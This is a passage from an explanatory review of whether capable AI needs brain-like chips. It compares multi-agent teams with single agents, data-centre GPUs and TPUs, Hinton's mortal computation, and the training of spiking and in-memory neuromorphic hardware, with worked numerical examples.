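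*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to the later stages of training, in which developers teach a finished network new skills and how to respond to users. The team started from a 7-billion-weight model and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The merged model scored 49.1 on average across seven kinds of task. A single model retrained on all four domains scored 47.8 when the team repeated only the final stages, and 50.5 when they also repeated an earlier stage of training on large amounts of text from each domain. The fully retrained model's lead was larger in code, where it scored 59.6 and the merged model scored 49.9.

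Their failures show how closely the parts must match. Simply averaging the weights of models trained separately on large amounts of text from different domains gave 6.5, a useless result. Keeping all the shared layers fixed, as Shi and colleagues had done, also worked badly at this stage. Morrison and colleagues got good results only by letting the shared layers change during the last stages and then averaging the different versions. Both studies support the fairly specific claim that networks that start as copies of one capable network can learn different things separately and then combine with little loss. Neither tested small networks that had trained separately from the start.

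### A patchwork of agents

Agents could be joined even more loosely, because they communicate in ordinary text. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. The paper defines AGI as a system able to do any task that humans routinely do.

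Tomašev and colleagues argue that a large enough network of AI agents might do everything a person can, even though no single agent has all of a person's abilities. Agents are uneven, sometimes solving hard problems and failing at easy ones, but they have different tools and specialise in different work, so one can often do what another cannot. Standard protocols now allow them to find each other and delegate tasks. Businesses also have a financial reason to use cheap specialists when a frontier model would be more than the job requires. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people could recognise such a network, which they call a patchwork AGI, by its ability to routinely solve tasks across many fields that no member can solve alone. They also warn that nobody might notice at first.

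The paper's main example is a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent plans the work, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another writes code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results. The paper concludes that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can. But each agent in this example is limited mainly by the tools it has. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code might produce the same report, so the example does not establish that the group is more intelligent than its members.

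The paper's other evidence, that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, is now weaker. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. If single agents keep improving this quickly, one of them may become generally intelligent before any patchwork does. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a later stage, in which many agents that are already generally intelligent form a more capable collective. That could happen even if joining small networks does not produce general intelligence.

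### One agent against several

Tomašev and colleagues offer a hypothesis without an experiment, but other researchers have compared teams of agents with single agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step combines their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but allows some direct discussion between agents. Every system had the same tools and instructions, and the researchers matched the total number of reasoning rounds. The table shows average scores across models and each team's change relative to the single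 agent.

| Type of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | −70% |

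Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely between tasks. In the financial tasks, three agents could look into news, company filings and operations at the same time, because none of them needed the others' findings to start. In the planning game, each action depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did any useful work. The team did poorly because it split up sequential work, not because the task was long.

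Teams of agents may do worse on longer sequential tasks. A single agent keeps its whole history in one place, while team members know only what others put in their messages. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases its argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a message written from some evidence cannot contain more information about the answer than the evidence itself. The message usually contains less. If each handover kept 98% of what mattered, only about two-thirds would remain after 20 handovers. In the paper's experiments with three families of models, single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require several linked steps, when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning. Teams may have an advantage on very long tasks, since each agent can keep part of the material in memory when the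 whole would not fit into one. None of these comparisons tested tasks that last for weeks.

Comparing a team with a single attempt by one agent is also unfair, because the team uses more computing. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams used 285% more tokens than single agents, and hybrid teams 515% more, so some of the gain in financial analysis may have come from extra computing. The extra computing could instead be used to run one model several times and take its most common answer. On a yes-or-no question, five independent attempts that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. Voting helps only if the attempts make different mistakes, and it lowers accuracy if each attempt is wrong more often than right.

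Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies. In 123 of the comparisons, a team beat a single attempt, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could vote over several attempts. Across all 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or matched resources, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average doesn't estimate how often teams help in general.

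*PACE* also includes an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model. Five copies debated exam questions for three rounds, using as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. They got 56.7% right, while a vote over 16 separate answers, which used fewer tokens, got 58.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Debate clearly made the copies more likely to be unanimous and wrong, which happened on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered separately.

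According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication between agents can help when each has different evidence, when something outside the team can check their work, or when they make different mistakes. The experiment tested the first condition by giving each of five agents only part of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates. One agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The team chose correctly 18.2% of the time after debating, which was worse than guessing but much better than the 1% it got by voting without discussion. Together the agents had the evidence they needed, but the small model they ran on shared all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases.

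Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule for when to use a team. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × b, where b is the single agent's score in standardised units. The predicted benefit reaches zero when the single agent scores about 45%, and above that, adding agents makes results worse. The rule is approximate, because the whole model explains only 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to.

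Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared teams of agents with a single agent in about 7,950 customer service conversations, where a simulated customer asked for help with flights, shopping or phone service. They registered their plan in advance and based each team's token budget on what the single agent used. The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and domain and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower. In two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

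Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in this test. The agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the tools that another agent had to use, and only about a quarter of its orders to change the database were carried out exactly as written. They built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment. A better-designed team might lose by less, so the result is stronger evidence that teams are easy to build badly than that they cannot work in customer service.

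### The size of the parts

The agents in all these experiments are themselves large networks, which confounds the results. Kim and colleagues built teams from models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team of four agents running GPT-5 is one very large network used four times, and most of its ability comes from its training in a data centre. Even the 81% gain in financial analysis is therefore evidence that large networks can usefully divide some kinds of work, but not that intelligence can come from small ones.

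Minsky's "agents" differ from the language models that are now called agents. *Examining the Society of Mind*, a study of Minsky's theory, warns against thinking of his societies as human communities, because people are general-purpose and his agents are highly specialised. Teams of language models are closer to human communities. Each model can read, plan, write code and hold a conversation by itself, which is most of what Minsky hoped mindless parts would do together.

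The results with smaller models are not encouraging. Llama 3.1 8B did badly at sharing evidence. In a smaller trial of the same task, DeepSeek-R1 14B agents with partial evidence got none of 50 questions right, although the same model answered all of them correctly when it had the full evidence. Combining Llama with a different small model, Qwen2.5 7B, made their mistakes less alike but improved their joint vote by only 0.3 points. Yang and Shi cite other work that found small models fail to collaborate at all below a minimum level of ability. Even these small models, with billions of weights, are far larger than Minsky's subroutines. None of the agent studies compared one large network with a team of small ones given the same total amount of training.

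## The case that parallel chips in a data centre are enough

People who think data-centre chips are enough can accept much of what Backus and Mead said. Moving data does use far more energy than arithmetic, and a brain runs on far less power than a rack of GPUs. They argue that hardware determines how quickly and efficiently a machine computes, but not what it can compute, and that parallel digital chips are now fast and efficient enough.

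### What a digital machine can imitate

In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could read a description of any other computing machine and imitate it. An ordinary computer can do the same within the limits of its memory. A neural network is easy to imitate because its forward pass contains only multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions.

A computer has to round numbers, but it can make the rounding error as small as necessary, since each extra binary digit halves it. Errors can grow from layer to layer, but even if every layer made them ten times larger, a network of 32 layers would need only about 106 extra digits to compensate. Real networks need far fewer digits. Developers usually calculate with 16 binary digits and can often store the weights in eight.

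The argument is less obvious for a brain or an analogue chip, where voltages vary continuously. Jim Stewartson, who writes about the AI industry on Substack, argues that no digital machine can simulate a brain because turning a physical quantity into bits discards the "infinite resolution of reality". He is disputing the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who holds that anyone with a theory of how the brain works can simulate it on a digital computer, quantum effects aside.

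Stewartson would be right if intelligence depended on infinitely fine detail in a physical quantity, but noise makes this unlikely. If a voltage can vary over 100 millivolts and random disturbances shift it by about one, the next component can distinguish roughly 100 levels, which seven bits can represent. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate that a synapse's strength carries about 4.7 bits, or some 26 distinguishable levels. On that basis, all the brain's synapses together store between 59 and 590 trillion bytes, which would fit in the main memory of about 740 to 7,400 H100s. The estimate ignores short-lived electrical and chemical signals, so the true figure could be higher, but that would require more memory, not a different kind of machine.

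A better objection comes from chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, asks why anyone should assume that digital machines can reproduce a mind if they fail at something so much simpler. He is mainly concerned with consciousness, but the objection would also apply to intelligence. One simple chaotic system starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step discards the first digit after the point. A computer that stores 50 digits has none left after 50 steps and gives zero from then on, whereas the exact sequence never settles for almost every starting value.

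The computer can follow the true path for 1,000 steps if it stores 1,000 digits, so with enough memory it can reach any required precision over any fixed time. It can also add a random digit at the far end at each step. The simulated path then differs from the true one but varies in the same way. A simulated brain probably needs no more than this, because a real brain is noisy too. If the same brain could start the same day twice, small disturbances would send it down different paths, but it would be equally intelligent on both.

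Universality would fail only if intelligence depended on a physical process that no finite calculation can approximate, even statistically, and that survives the noise in a warm brain. Highfield points out that Turing proved that no computer can solve some well-defined mathematical problems. Nobody has shown that people can solve those problems in general either. Quantum effects are a more practical worry. A digital computer can calculate them, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of particles. If thinking relied on quantum effects across large parts of the brain, digital machines might be too slow to reproduce it, though there is little evidence that it does.

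Universality alone is a weak claim. A machine that did one operation a second could run GPT-3 if it had enough memory, but it would take about 11,000 years to produce each token. Defenders of ordinary chips therefore also have to show that the chips can keep their arithmetic units busy.

### One fetch, many inputs

The memory bottleneck weighs less than it seems because a chip can use each fetched weight for a whole batch of inputs. How To Scale Your Model measures the effect by the number of FLOP that a chip performs for each byte it moves. For a layer with D inputs and F outputs, a batch of B and two bytes per number, this is

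FLOP per byte = (B × D × F) ÷ (B × D + D × F + B × F).

The three terms in the denominator count the layer's inputs, weights and outputs. Only the weights term, D × F, stays the same as the batch grows. For the example layer of a million weights, the formula and the H100's peak speeds give the following times.

| Inputs in the batch | FLOP per byte | Time to move the data | Time for the arithmetic | Time per input |
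|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 600 ns | 2 ns | 600 ns |
| 300 | 188 | 960 ns | 610 ns | 3.2 ns |
| 1,000 | 333 | 1,790 ns | 2,020 ns | 2.0 ns |

The last column assumes that the chip moves data and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two sets its speed. With a batch of 1,000, the chip does 1,000 times as much arithmetic as with a single input but moves only three times as much data, so memory no longer limits its speed. Reading and writing memory also goes from using about 270 times as much energy as the arithmetic to using slightly less. If the chip had to fetch only the weights, the arithmetic would take as long as moving the data at a batch of 300. In a layer this small, the inputs and outputs add a good deal of traffic, which raises the break-even point to about 720. In the much wider layers of large language models, it is close to 300 on a GPU and 240 on a TPU.

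These counts are of tokens rather than users or documents, so they are easy to reach in training. If 128 GPUs share 512 passages of 4,096 tokens each, every GPU handles about 16,000 tokens, more than 50 times what it needs. Other factors usually limit an H100 to 80 to 85% of its peak speed.

Splitting a layer between chips causes a similar problem, because the chips have to exchange partial results. How To Scale Your Model gives an example of two TPUs joined by a link that carries 45 billion bytes a second each way. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if the layer has more than about 8,755 inputs. The example layer has 1,000, so the exchange would take almost nine times as long as the arithmetic. Large layers therefore make better use of many chips than small ones do, which is partly why developers with a data centre tend to build large networks.

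Weight reuse has limits once the network is in service. A server must keep a working record of each conversation in memory beside the weights, and memory can fill up before the batch is large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. A later chapter of How To Scale Your Model describes such a case on a TPU v5e, which has 16 gigabytes of main memory. Each new token takes at least as long as reading all of that memory once, about 19 milliseconds, so a reply of 512 tokens takes nearly ten seconds while most of the arithmetic units are idle. Engineers can spread the network over more chips to make room for a bigger batch, which works if enough people are using the service.

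Batching gives no benefit if each input needs its own weights. With 8-bit numbers, the chip then does about two operations for every byte it moves, however large the batch, while a TPU v5e needs about 486 to stay busy. This matters for a kind of learning that supporters of brain-like hardware care about, in which each user has a personal copy of a network that changes continuously with experience. A data centre could not then fetch one set of weights and use it for every user, and the memory bottleneck would return almost in full.

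With a shared network and large batches, however, ordinary chips compare surprisingly well even with the brain. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by a typical speaking rate of 200 words a minute, which gives 6 joules a word. He finds from public measurements that 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips use less energy per word than this. He uses a simple model in which the energy per token is m + k/b, where m is the energy to process one token, k is the energy to load the weights and b is the batch size. A large batch makes k/b small, but with a single user each token takes the full k. The comparison is also rough because a brain does much more than talk with those 20 watts. Olin-Ammentorp counts all of the power towards speech, arguing that a brain can't switch the rest off.

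### From graphics to neural networks

By the 1980s researchers knew how to train networks of several layers, but on the processors of the time they could train only small ones. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford University reported that a graphics chip could train a large network up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor. This cut the training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

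In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton persuaded the wider field with AlexNet, a network they entered in an image recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The three researchers had trained its 60 million weights for five to six days on two GPUs made for video games. Neither GPU had enough memory for the whole network, so each held half of it.

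In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses another pair of experiments to show how much the chips mattered. A 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. The method of calculation had hardly changed, but the GPUs kept thousands of arithmetic units busy with matrix multiplication, while a general processor spent most of its time waiting for data.

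### What the chips have produced

By 2026 the defenders' best evidence was what networks trained on parallel chips could do. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, or two full working days. Even Highfield, who thinks that language models only seem to have minds, writes that they appear to have "sailed through" Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a written conversation.

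Developers publish less about the chips behind their models than about the models' scores. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on its own TPUs. Anthropic has said that it uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips (another kind of AI accelerator) and Nvidia's GPUs, but this describes its computing in general, not the specific chips that trained Mythos Preview. DeepSeek gives more detail about an older model, DeepSeek-V3, which it reports training for a little under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. All of these are digital chips that fetch most of their weights from separate memory, and none of the three companies has reported training a model of this class on neuromorphic or in-memory hardware.

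This refutes the claim that capable machine intelligence is impossible without brain-like chips, at least for work a person could do at a computer. It does not show that the same chips will be enough for everything people do. Employers expect professionals to complete far more than half of their tasks, and METR's tasks, most of which involve software, leave out physical skill and learning on the job.

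### The 2022 debate

Before most of this evidence existed, the journal *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering* sponsored a debate on whether neuromorphic systems were the future of high-performance computing. Kwabena Boahen of Stanford and Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins University argued that they were. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Bill Dally, chief scientist at Nvidia, urged caution. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Boahen and Etienne-Cummings run neuromorphic laboratories and Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that neural networks run on.

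According to Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?*, Boahen said that success depended on packing ever more components together, as the chip industry had done for decades, and that stacking them in three dimensions would help. Dally's main objection was that pulses are an inefficient way to represent numbers. If a neuron expresses a number by how often it fires, it needs up to 255 pulses for a value that eight binary digits can hold. Etienne-Cummings stressed that the information in a neural system lies in the intervals between pulses. A single pulse that can arrive in any of 256 time slots carries as much information as eight binary digits, but the receiver may have to wait through all 256 slots to read it. Timing therefore uses fewer pulses but takes longer, which suits a sensor that is quiet most of the time but not a chip that has to multiply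 large matrices as fast as it can.

LeCun said that the analogue electronics were very difficult to build and integrate, and asked whether a revolution in technology was coming. But he saw a use for neuromorphic circuits as accelerators for particular jobs, such as those in augmented-reality glasses. Dally thought they would be useful for simulating biology, and Etienne-Cummings expected them to connect computers to the body in devices such as prosthetics. The four speakers disagreed less about these specialised uses than the title of the debate suggests.

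Before a debate sponsored by a neuromorphic journal, 46% of the audience agreed that neuromorphic systems were the future of high-performance computing. Afterwards 56% did, so the advocates evidently argued well. But that audience was not a representative sample of engineers, and the motion was about high-performance computing, not about whether intelligence needs neuromorphic systems.

LeCun, who is cautious about brain-like chips, also doubts that large language models will lead to human-level intelligence, because he thinks a system has to learn how the physical world behaves and not only how people write about it. His objection is to what developers train their networks to do. The alternative networks he has worked on learn to predict what happens in video, and they also train on GPUs.

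### Hinton's mortal computers

In December 2022 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the AlexNet paper an award for its lasting influence. Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton’s Forward-Forward Algorithm Charts a New Path for Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Hinton used his keynote at the same conference to propose an alternative to backpropagation, the usual training method. The proposal was part of his case for abandoning the digital machines on which AlexNet had succeeded.

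Backpropagation requires knowing how each layer's output responds to a small change in its input. A digital computer can calculate this exactly, but an analogue chip contains millions of slightly different components whose behaviour nobody has measured. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Hinton, 2022) describes a method in which neurons do not have to pass this information back or store their earlier activity. The network makes two forward passes, one on real data, such as an image with its correct label, and one on "negative" data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer computes its own score, often the sum of the squares of its outputs, and adjusts its weights to raise the score for real data and lower it for negative data. If a layer's outputs are 3, 1 and 2, its score is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. With a threshold of 10, the layer gives the data a probability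 of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%, of being real. Training a layer requires measuring only its own inputs and outputs, so it can learn without an accurate model of the chip.

Weights that a chip learns in this way suit the quirks of that chip. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's statement that such weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", so that the computation "dies with the hardware". He called such machines mortal, in contrast to digital programs, which can move to a new computer when the old one fails. In return, the chips could use very little power, and manufacturers would not have to make them precisely. In the paper that went with the talk, Hinton suggested that mortal computation might be the only way to run a network of a trillion weights on a few watts. But ArnoldIT's *Mortal Computation* (2022) quotes a press report that he told the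 audience mortal computers would not replace digital ones.

Universality also applies to mortal hardware. If engineers measured every component of a mortal chip, a digital computer could simulate the chip to any required precision. The measurements might be impractical, but that would not mean the chip did anything a digital computer cannot.

Within a few months Hinton was emphasising the advantages of digital computers. MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain, and that he changed his mind around the time he left Google in May 2023. Hinton (2023) explains why in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Mortal computers can pass on what they have learned only if a younger machine learns to imitate an older one's outputs. Digital copies of one network can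 train on thousands of different datasets at once and then average their weight changes.

Suppose three copies of a model start with the same weights and train on different batches of equal size. For one weight, the three batches give changes of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.05. If every copy applies the average, +0.02, the result is the same as if one machine had processed all three batches. This is ordinary data parallelism. Mortal machines can't do it, because a given weight does not have the same effect in two different devices.

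Computers can exchange information far faster than people can by speaking. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that human speech carries around ten bits a second. At that rate, sending GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, would take almost 9,000 years, while a link carrying 100 billion bytes a second would take 3.5 seconds. The comparison exaggerates how long teaching takes, since a student doesn't need every weight to learn something useful, but it still shows why a network trained on many machines can absorb far more text than any one person could read. Hinton adds that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware, and he concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge.

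The claim needs some qualification. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an opinion piece in South Korea's OhmyNews, objects that language models in service do not learn from their users in real time. Their weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, and what looks like learning is usually stored text from the conversation. The piece also notes that copies do not calculate in exactly the same way, since rounding can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. Both points are correct. The first contradicts the popular picture of 10,000 assistants that all know at once what one of them has just found out. The second matters little, because data parallelism works during training despite small rounding differences, and a network acquires most of its knowledge in training.

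Pooling also poses a problem for the proposal to join many small networks, because the copies have to stay nearly identical. To do so, they must exchange updates over links fast enough to carry them. Simply averaging the weights of networks that have drifted too far apart does not work, as Morrison and colleagues found when they merged models trained on different subjects.

### The hardware lottery

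Hinton treats the success of backpropagation as a point in favour of digital machines. Hooker's essay gives a reason to be careful with that inference. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Companies developed GPUs for video games. Methods that relied mostly on matrix multiplication ran fast on them, attracted researchers and money, and led chip companies to add still more matrix hardware.

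One of Hooker's examples is capsule networks, another idea of Hinton's. He and his colleagues designed them to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, which ordinary image networks do badly. Their calculations do not break down neatly into matrix multiplications, so they run reasonably well on general processors but slowly on GPUs and TPUs. This made it hard for researchers to test them at scale. Hooker warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue unconventional research ideas. SIGARCH, a professional group of computer architects, similarly observes in a blog post that modern chips are designed mainly for the commercially valuable parts of today's networks.

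The Transformer is now the obvious candidate for a hardware lottery winner. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls it "the ultimate winner of the GPU era" and claims that its extreme parallelism hides how much data it needs to learn, but the paper is promoting a rival design and is not a neutral source. The more even-handed *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) grants that the lottery speeds up research by concentrating effort on what already works, but warns that hardware built for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect other designs, such as language models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. Google's TPU layout may have lasted so long because it suits neural networks in general, or because only designs that suited it had a chance to take over.

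Supporters of other hardware conclude from this history that engineers should deliberately design algorithms and chips together. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) observes that the two always shape each other, whether or not anyone intends it, and proposes designing learning methods around the physics of electronic circuits, as current methods grew up around the GPU. The benefits are still uncertain. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), which develops Hinton's training method, describes further energy savings on analogue hardware as theoretically achievable and lists problems that engineers would have to solve first.

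The lottery argument is a good reply to the claim that GPU-friendly methods must be the best because they won. It is weaker against the claim that data-centre chips are enough, since a method can be good enough without being the best available. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can rerun history with different chips to see which ideas would have won.

Researchers can also detect some advantages of ideas that lose the hardware lottery, because a GPU can simulate other designs. Even if each run is slow, they can measure how much data a rival method needs and how well it performs. If a brain-inspired method learned as much as a Transformer from a hundredth of the text, an experiment on ordinary chips could reveal it. But some advantages appear only at large scale. Neural networks looked unimpressive for decades on processors too slow to train big ones, and a small simulation in the 1990s would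 have given little hint of what they could do in 2012.

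## Whether brain-like chips can train and run capable networks

Brain-like chips have run neural networks for more than a decade, but most of those networks were small, and engineers usually trained them on GPUs and then copied the weights to the chips. Running a trained network is much easier than training one. To rival a data centre, these chips would have to run networks large enough for demanding work, though GPUs could still do the training.

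### A spiking neuron, step by step

An ordinary unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number. A spiking neuron keeps a running voltage and sends a pulse, or spike, only when the voltage reaches a threshold. The most widely used version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, describe with the equation

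τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I.

V is the voltage, and V_rest is the level it returns to without input. I is the incoming current, R is the resistance that turns current into voltage, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. After a spike, the voltage usually returns to V_rest and starts to build up again.

A digital chip calculates this in small time steps. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, each step lasts 5 milliseconds, the resting voltage is 0 and the threshold is 10 millivolts. In each step the voltage moves a quarter of the way towards R × I. The table shows one neuron under three steady inputs.

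| Time | R × I = 8 mV | R × I = 16 mV | R × I = 32 mV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 ms | 3.5 | 7.0 | 14.0, spike |
| 15 ms | 4.6 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| 20 ms | 5.5 | 10.9, spike | 14.0, spike |

The weakest input never causes a spike, because the voltage levels off at 8 millivolts. The middle one causes 50 spikes a second and the strongest 100. Shorter steps would give more accurate timings.

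A spike is either present or absent, so when one arrives the chip doesn't multiply, but only adds the weight of each connection to the receiving neuron's input. If 20 of the 1,000 inputs to the example layer fire in one time step, the chip does 20,000 additions, whereas a GPU would do a million multiplications and a million additions. But a spiking network usually needs several time steps to produce an answer. After 50 such steps the chip has done a million additions, and most of the saving is gone. Spiking therefore helps when a few spikes are enough to convey the information. For this reason, Dally objected in the 2022 debate to neurons that represent a number by how often they fire.

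### Multiplying with a grid of memory cells

In-memory chips save energy in another way, because the currents in a grid of memory cells do the multiplying and adding. By Ohm's law, the total current in column j is

I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i,

where V_i is the voltage on row i, which stands for an input, and G_ij is the conductance of the cell where row i meets column j, which stands for a weight.

Suppose a grid has two rows, at 0.2 and 0.1 volts. If the cells in the first column have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, that column carries 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 4 microamperes. If the cells in the second column have conductances of 30 and 5 microsiemens, it carries 30 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 6.5 microamperes. Both results appear at once, and a bigger grid would take about as long. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually use two cells for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

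Other circuits then have to turn the currents back into binary numbers, and higher precision takes more time and energy. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives the speed and efficiency of HERMES, an IBM research chip with 64 such cores. In its fast, low-precision mode, the chip does 63.1 trillion operations a second, at 9.76 trillion operations a second per watt. In its high-precision mode, both figures fall to about a quarter.

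### Why training is the harder job

Training needs a gradient, and a spike does not provide a usable one. In the table above, the neuron with the middle input is at 9.3 millivolts after 15 milliseconds. Raising a weight by 1% would still leave it below the threshold, so its output at that moment would not change. The derivative of a spike is zero except at the threshold, where it is infinite. A backward pass that used this derivative would give almost every weight a gradient of zero, and the network would learn nothing.

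The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The forward pass keeps its all-or-nothing spikes, but the backward pass pretends that the neuron followed a smooth curve. Hunter and colleagues use the sigmoid,

σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−αx)),

where x is the distance from the threshold and α sets the steepness. With α = 1, the slope of this curve is about 0.22 for a neuron 0.75 millivolts below the threshold, but only 0.002 for one that is 6 millivolts below. A neuron that nearly fired therefore gets a substantial correction and a distant one gets almost none. The method does work, although the gradient it follows is an approximation.

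Spiking networks are slow to train on ordinary hardware. A spiking neuron's voltage depends on its earlier voltages, so the training program has to store every time step and work back through all of them. Hunter and colleagues compared an ordinary control network with a spiking one, each with up to 256 units in a hidden layer, on a simulated two-legged robot that learns to walk. They found no significant difference in how well the robots walked, but the spiking version took 61 minutes to train on average and the ordinary one took 21. Both versions trained on a conventional computer and used two ordinary helper networks to evaluate the robot's actions during training. Hunter and colleagues expect neuromorphic hardware to reduce the extra training time, but they did not test this.

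Engineers can avoid the problem by training an ordinary network on GPUs and converting it to a spiking one. In a simple conversion, a unit whose output is 0.6 becomes a neuron that fires in six time steps out of ten. Ten steps can express a value only to the nearest tenth, and a hundred steps to the nearest hundredth, so greater accuracy takes more time steps and more spikes. Conversion also leaves the chip dependent on GPUs for all of the network's training.

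Analogue devices are also difficult to use because no two cells behave identically, and some change after programming. In phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the arrangement of atoms in a small piece of glass-like material, the conductance usually falls with time according to G(t) = G₀ (t/t₀)^(−ν). If ν is 0.05, a cell loses about 43% of its conductance between one second and one day after programming. A chip could correct for this if every cell lost the same share, but cells drift at different rates.

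Small random errors partly cancel when a chip adds many products. A thousand products of about the same size and with random signs typically add up to about 32 times the size of one product. If each is wrong by a random 5%, the errors typically add up to about 1.6 times the size of one product, or 5% of the result. A trained network can often tolerate that. Training is more sensitive because it makes a very large number of tiny changes to the weights, and a cell with 16 distinguishable levels can't record a change of a thousandth of its range. The chip can keep a precise copy of every weight in digital memory and reprogram a cell only when the changes have built up, but this brings back the memory traffic that the design was meant to remove.

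A third remedy replaces the backward pass with local rules, under which each synapse changes according to what its two neurons do. In a common version, the synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The chip needs no record of the whole network and can learn while in use. But a synapse in an early layer gets no information about whether its change improved the final answer, so some rules add a signal that reaches every synapse, such as a reward. Hinton's forward-forward method is also local, since each layer learns from its own score.

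In *All On-Board* (2026), the Loihi 2 chip learns a small control task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. It uses Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Suppose the estimate for pushing left is 7, the push earns a reward of 1, and the highest estimate for the next action is 8. If future rewards count for 90%, the estimate should have been 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the program raises it to reduce the error of 1.2. Both the learning and the cart simulation run on the Loihi 2 board. During training, Loihi 2 drew about 600 times less power than a CPU and made each weight update 2.8 times faster, so it used over 1,000 times less energy to train equally well.

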